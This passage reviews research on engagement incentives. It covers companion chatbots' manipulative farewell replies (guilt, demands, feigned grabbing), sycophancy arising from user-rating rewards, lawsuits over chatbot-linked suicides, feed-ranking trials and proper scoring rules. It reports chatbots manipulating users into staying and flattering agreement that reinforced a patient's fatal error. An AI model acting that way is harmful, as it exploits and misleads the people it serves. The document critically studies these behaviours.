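| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claims that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
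| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The abstract reports up to 14 times as much engagement, but even the most effective reply kept people for less than 90 seconds longer. Some people were curious, others were annoyed, and many answered out of politeness; enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

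This resembles the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a platform can lengthen sessions only until users decide that visiting isn't worth it. But the participants had known their companion for just 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may find it harder to leave, and lonely people may have fewer alternatives.

The design of the apps is better evidence of intent than what the chatbots say, because someone has to program a button or a pop-up. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular companion apps step by step and found features in all of them that served engagement or sales at the user's expense. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to. Linky sets daily tasks and includes slot-machine games. People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions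 ended every message with another question. A question can show interest or prolong a conversation, and it is often impossible to tell from a transcript alone which purpose it served.

### The lawsuits

Cheng and colleagues cite a lawsuit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, reported by CNN in August 2025, as an example of the risks of sycophancy. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai. Rauh and colleagues cite press reports that a Character.ai chatbot allegedly played a key role in the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, that a Chai chatbot encouraged a man to end his life, and that ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old detailed instructions for suicide. These accounts come from press reports and complaints, not court findings.

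Court documents could show that a company set targets for daily users or conversation length. A target for daily users would not be surprising at OpenAI, which has said publicly that it tracks return visits. A plaintiff who blames such a target for a death would still have to show that it changed how the company trained the model, that the training changed the replies the person who died received, and that different replies would have led to a different outcome. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update provides some evidence that a reward changed the replies, but the reward was user ratings, and the update was in use for only a few days. The account provides little evidence about conversations in other months or with other companies' chatbots.

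### Engagement targets, raters or haste

Sycophancy may come from engagement targets, but it may also arise because the people who rate answers prefer agreement, whatever the company's business model. A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants across four kinds of task and concluded that it probably reflects how developers train such models. Cheng and colleagues found it in all 11 assistants they tested, from companies with quite different businesses, which fits a shared training method better than any one company's targets. In a letter to Science quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng calls sycophancy a "predictable by-product" of such training.

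The two explanations overlap, because a thumbs-up can both rate an answer's quality and show that a customer is happy. But they make different predictions. If raters' taste is the main cause, sycophancy should persist in a chatbot whose owner has no interest in return visits, and replacing ordinary users with experts who check the answers should help more than changing the business model. If engagement targets are the main cause, companies should be reluctant to remove sycophancy once they find it. OpenAI removed the April version within days, although users had liked it in tests. But that version had attracted public ridicule, and the company might have kept a milder one.

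Haste helps explain why a sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached the public, but not why training had made it sycophantic. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and overrode its testers' doubts. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to look for sycophancy.

In experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues showed that thumbs-up ratings alone can produce harmful agreement. The warmth study shows that agreement can also increase without any such reward. Either cause can therefore be enough under some conditions, and only the companies have the records to tell how much each contributed to a particular chatbot's agreement.

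### What case reports leave open

Manoranjan and colleagues begin with a New York Times report about an elderly man with leukaemia. A chatbot persuaded him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. His son consulted two doctors who had written a study the chatbot cited, and both said the chatbot was wrong. The man eventually accepted treatment, but by then it was too late.

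The case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a fatal mistake even when better advice is available, but not how often this happens. Rauh and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. If one in 10,000 of them developed serious delusions each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 80,000 people, many of whom would have discussed their delusions with ChatGPT. Journalists and lawyers could then collect hundreds of alarming transcripts even if ChatGPT had caused none of the delusions.

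Case reports can also miss harm. Someone who follows bad advice and blames bad luck has no reason to contact a reporter, and people in the Science study often thought the flattering chatbot was objective. Cases where a chatbot persuaded a patient to see a doctor in time also get little attention.

Establishing causes from a transcript is just as hard. Chandra and colleagues' model shows how a sycophantic chatbot could lead even a careful reasoner to a false belief, but a person who is already becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more and steer it towards their delusion. Either process would produce a long conversation in which the claims grow stranger and the chatbot agrees.

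Companies already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users, so they could separate the two by comparing how often people given each version later describe a crisis, stop a treatment or report seeing a doctor. But even a large test might record few such events, and a chat log often ends before the outcome is known. The A/B test of the April update instead compared how much people liked the model, which OpenAI could measure within days.

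## Trials of other rewards

To replace harmful rewards, researchers have tried giving readers different buttons, ranking feeds by something other than predicted engagement, and paying forecasters for accuracy. Most of the feed trials measured what people shared or how they felt about their opponents, and only a few checked whether anyone's judgement improved.

### Buttons for trust

People may dislike a true report that a party they oppose has won an election, but they have less reason to distrust it. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether "trust" and "distrust" buttons would reward accuracy better than likes do.

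In one trial, 106 Americans reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them false. They pressed "distrust" 16 percentage points more often on false posts than on true ones, but "dislike" only 3 points more often. They pressed "trust" 10 points more often on true posts than on false ones, and "like" 6 points more often.

New participants then decided whether to share each post. They believed the reactions they saw were live, but the counts came from the first group. One experiment, with 288 people, showed each person a single kind of count or none. Another, with 391 people, showed both counts of a pair and used 40 posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted about equally. The sharing rates in this table are approximate, calculated from the reported overall rates and the reported gaps between true and false posts.

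| Feedback people saw | True posts shared | False posts shared |
|---|---|---|
| First sharing experiment: none | 32% | 24% |
| Likes | 37% | 29% |
| Trusts | 39% | 22% |
| Second sharing experiment: none | 26% | 25% |
| Likes and dislikes | 33% | 28% |
| Trusts and distrusts | 41% | 31% |

In both experiments, the gap between true and false posts shared was more than twice as large with the new buttons as with the usual ones. Total sharing did not fall, and in the second experiment it rose. The second experiment doesn't support Globig and colleagues' conclusion that the buttons also reduced the sharing of misinformation. People who saw trusts and distrusts shared more false posts, as well as more true ones, than people who saw likes and dislikes. False posts made up a slightly smaller proportion of what they shared, about 43% compared with 47%.

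Participants also rated how accurate each post was, from 0 to 100. In the first sharing experiment, their average error was 47 points with trust or distrust counts and 51 with like or dislike counts. Someone who answered 50 every time would have had an error of 50. A similar improvement appeared in three of four experiments, including repeats. It may not reflect better judgement, because trust counts also show people what others believe, and participants could have copied those beliefs.

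The buttons might work less well on a real platform. The people who supplied the reactions had nothing to gain from pressing "distrust" dishonestly, but if a feed ranked posts by trust, partisans would have a reason to press it on true posts that hurt their side. A crowd can also reward only what it already recognises as true. Nobody can tell in October whether the public-health adviser's one-in-five estimate is right, and a confident estimate of 90% might win more trust.

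### Five rankings over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the order and content of the feed but not the buttons. They randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or one of five new rankings, and ran the experiment from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension altered each person's feeds on all three platforms.

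One ranking moved up posts and comments that software rated as constructive, for example because they showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. A second also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that challenge stereotypes, such as one about Texas producing more solar energy than California. A fourth used a form of bridging-based ranking, replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value. The last filled up to 15% of the feed with news from 95 reliable outlets.

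The table shows the effects on affective polarisation and news knowledge, in standard deviations, and on active time, in minutes a day.

| Ranking | Polarisation | News knowledge | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | +0.041 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042 | −0.028 | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.019 | −0.46 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
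| Appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.019 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51 |
| Add news | −0.044 | −0.089 | −0.38 | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.32 |

The overall fall in polarisation was statistically significant but tiny. People's feelings about the two parties moved 1.5 degrees closer together on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party.

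Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier rankings need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. The increase in time spent on X is the best evidence for this, but it may not describe all five rankings. On every platform, the reported overall effect on time matches the effect of the first two rankings alone to within a thousandth of a minute. The reported effect on X is 0.32 minutes, while a simple average of the five rankings' effects would be 0.13. The other three rankings started about a month later, and the statistical model may have left them with almost no comparable control users. If so, they hardly influence the overall effect.

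The most important result for the quality of judgement is that news knowledge did not change. Even the ranking that added news did not improve it. Each survey showed participants five recent headlines, usually with two or three altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.11 to 0.07 standard deviations, so a large improvement is unlikely. The rankings also did not change people's estimates of how much the other party supports political violence. By contrast, Northwestern University reported that the diversified Bluesky feed improved one belief about other people, namely how they view toxic posts.

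Participants may have had too little exposure to the changed feeds, since they spent only eight or nine minutes a day on the three sites and the extension could not change the feeds on their phones. The test was also crude because it had only five questions, and the headlines came from the top stories on Google News, which many people would have seen anyway.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other party may be "just kind of a downer". It also argues that the benefits would be larger than in the experiment if a platform adopted such a ranking, because journalists and politicians would adapt to it. Some of the team are now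 building such rankings for Bluesky and related apps, which could test this prediction.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

An earlier experiment on X targeted hostility more directly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to flag political posts with at least four of eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. For a week, a browser extension moved an average of 85 flagged posts a day lower in the feed for one group and added 11 a day for another. Compared with their control groups, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party and the second felt 2.5 degrees colder.

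Stray and colleagues treat their 1.5 degrees as a similar result, but they measured the gap between feelings about the two parties, while Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the other party. The two results match more clearly in direction than in size. Warmer feelings are not necessarily more accurate, and Piccardi and colleagues did not test what people knew.

It is uncertain whether less hostile feeds reduce engagement on a platform. The 2024 version of the study found no significant effect. But in the version published in Science in 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. ScienceBlog reports that they also engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

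### Filtering out toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that removing toxic posts altogether made people feel worse. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic.

After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people with the filter than in the control group. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Removing a similar proportion of posts at random for some people in the control group had no effect on their symptoms, so the harm did not come simply from seeing fewer posts.

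The filter also increased loneliness, by 0.34 standard deviations. Its effect on symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from friends and other ordinary users. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognisable side came from the user's own side. A cousin's furious post about a hospital closure may count as toxic, but the reader also learns from it what the cousin is worried about. The toxicity score is also a proxy, and the filter hid every post that scored above a threshold, regardless of its other value to the reader.

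These findings need to be replicated. The analysis includes only 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, and the researchers added the loneliness questions only after the main survey of the first wave. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving toxic posts down did not measurably change well-being. The results may differ because that trial used a different questionnaire, or because demoting posts is safer than hiding them.

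### Asking users what they want

A platform could let users decide what their feeds reward. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 basic values. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranked posts by the weighted sum. If someone gives "caring" a weight of 1, "wealth" a weight of −1 and every other value a weight of 0, a post that scores 5 on caring and 2 on wealth gets 3 points.

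In the first test, 141 people compared two rankings of posts from their own X feeds, one by engagement and the other by a value they held strongly. They correctly identified the value-based ranking in 76% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. In another test, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value, and their feeds became harder to recognise as they combined more values. The resulting order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's.

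These tests show that a feed can noticeably reflect stated preferences, but they do not show that its readers judge better. Accuracy is not among the 19 values, so a user who asks for more posts about caring will see a false story about a sick child as readily as a true one.

Platforms already use some signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, along with public and leaked evidence. Some platforms score the quality of posts, using paid raters or software trained on their ratings. Five of the seven also asked users about particular posts, such as whether a post was worth their time. Since few people answer, the platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted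 and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4% of the variation.

Quality signals can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, and a test that short would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

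Both companies measured success by increased use of the platform, so the results don't show that anyone became better informed. They do suggest that a platform that wants people to return has some reason to care about quality. Workshop participants reported that quality and engagement conflict more for political and health content. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms said they had special rankings for civic and health content.

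### Paying for accuracy

Forecasts allow a more direct reward, because events eventually show which were right. Suppose the adviser believes that hospitals will overflow with probability p but reports r. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on her report. The second is zero if r = p and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*.

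Some rules that look just as fair are not proper. Suppose the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it. The expected penalty would be

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p)

If p is below one half, this is smallest when r = 0, so an adviser who believed there was a 20% chance of overflow would do best to report a chance of zero.

The Brier score also rewards research. Suppose checking the hospital data would reveal that the chance is either 40% or zero, and the adviser thinks the two are equally likely. Without checking, she reports 20% and expects a score of 0.16. If she checks and reports what she finds, her expected score is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.12, which is better.

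But honesty is her best policy only if nothing else she cares about depends on the forecast. Suppose a ministry deducts 1,000 pounds times her Brier score from her fee, while every extra percentage point of alarm brings her 4 pounds of television work. She then does best to choose the r that maximises

400r − 1,000(r − p)²

which is p + 400/2,000, or p + 0.2. She reports 40% instead of 20%. Doubling the ministry's payment for accuracy would halve the exaggeration, but no finite payment would remove it. The ministry could remove it by forbidding paid appearances, though it would then lose whatever the public gained from hearing her.

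### When only the winner gets paid

The Brier score is proper, but a prize that goes only to the best score depends on rank, and this distorts forecasts much as competition for attention does. If ten forecasters all believe that the chance of an epidemic is 30%, and nine honestly report 30% while one reports 29%, that one will win if there is no epidemic, which they all consider 70% likely.

Witkowski and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, repair this with a lottery. Let S be 1 minus a forecaster's Brier score, so that higher is better. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

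1/n + (S − average S of the others)/n

These chances always add up to 1, and none is negative. A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. In the example, someone who reports 100% instead of 30% cuts her chance of winning from 10% to 5.1%.

But luck matters more in a lottery. If one forecaster predicts an event perfectly and nine others say 50%, she wins only 12.5% of the time. With many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but the number needed can be large. Over 100 such events, the perfect forecaster would win about 12 or 13 lotteries and each rival about 10, a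 lead that luck could easily reverse.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency serving the American intelligence services, ran the best-known forecasting tournament. Research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for geopolitical events. Tetlock co-led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. His 2014 paper on forecasting tournaments attributes the team's success to training, teamwork, grouping the best forecasters together, and better ways of combining forecasts.

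The project randomly assigned people to some of these conditions. Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. This is good evidence that people can learn to forecast better, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward, since everyone received scores. Members got a fixed payment for taking part, while accuracy earned them a place on the leaderboard and possible promotion to an elite team. This was also a kind of attention, but it depended on being right. Rathje and colleagues did vary the payment for accuracy, and found that paying people led them to judge about one more headline in 16 correctly.

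### Outcomes that arrive late

Tournaments work best with many questions whose answers are known within months. Some medical judgements meet these conditions. Before a biopsy, a doctor can state the probability that a lump is cancerous, and a hospital can calculate Brier scores from hundreds of such cases. Judgements about whether a treatment prolongs life are harder to score, because finding out may take years and each patient receives only one of the alternatives.

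When the main outcome is distant, an organisation can score forecasts of earlier outcomes. A ministry could ask the adviser every week how many patients will be admitted in the next seven days, and intelligence analysts could forecast whether a ceasefire will last until June. These scores would reveal overconfidence quickly. However, they measure skill at the long-range question only indirectly, and someone who forecasts ordinary weeks well may still miss the start of an epidemic.

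A further problem with decisions about prevention is that a proper scoring rule gives an adviser no reason to be honest about an option that her own forecast leads others to reject. Suppose the ministry asks for the chance of overflow with and without extra beds. An adviser who wants the beds can say 90% for the case without them, even if she believes the chance is lower. If the ministry then buys the beds, nobody can score that forecast.

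In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues (2021) propose dealing with missing outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting what another panel of skilled forecasters will say. Forecasts can then be scored quickly, even for options that nobody chooses. But this rewards agreement with an audience, so it depends on the panel being well informed and the two groups not sharing the same mistake. Choosing the panel by its record on questions with known answers would help more with getting a well-informed panel than with avoiding shared mistakes.

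Trust buttons and user surveys help less, because the people using them don't know the outcome either. Raters can check whether a health post describes existing evidence correctly, but not whether its forecast will come true. Reducing the reward for engagement is more practical because it doesn't require knowing the outcome. A platform can stop promoting health posts based on the replies it expects them to get, and a ministry can pay its adviser a fixed fee for long-range warnings while scoring her weekly forecasts. She would still have a reason to exaggerate if she continued her television work, but the ministry could use her weekly record to notice.
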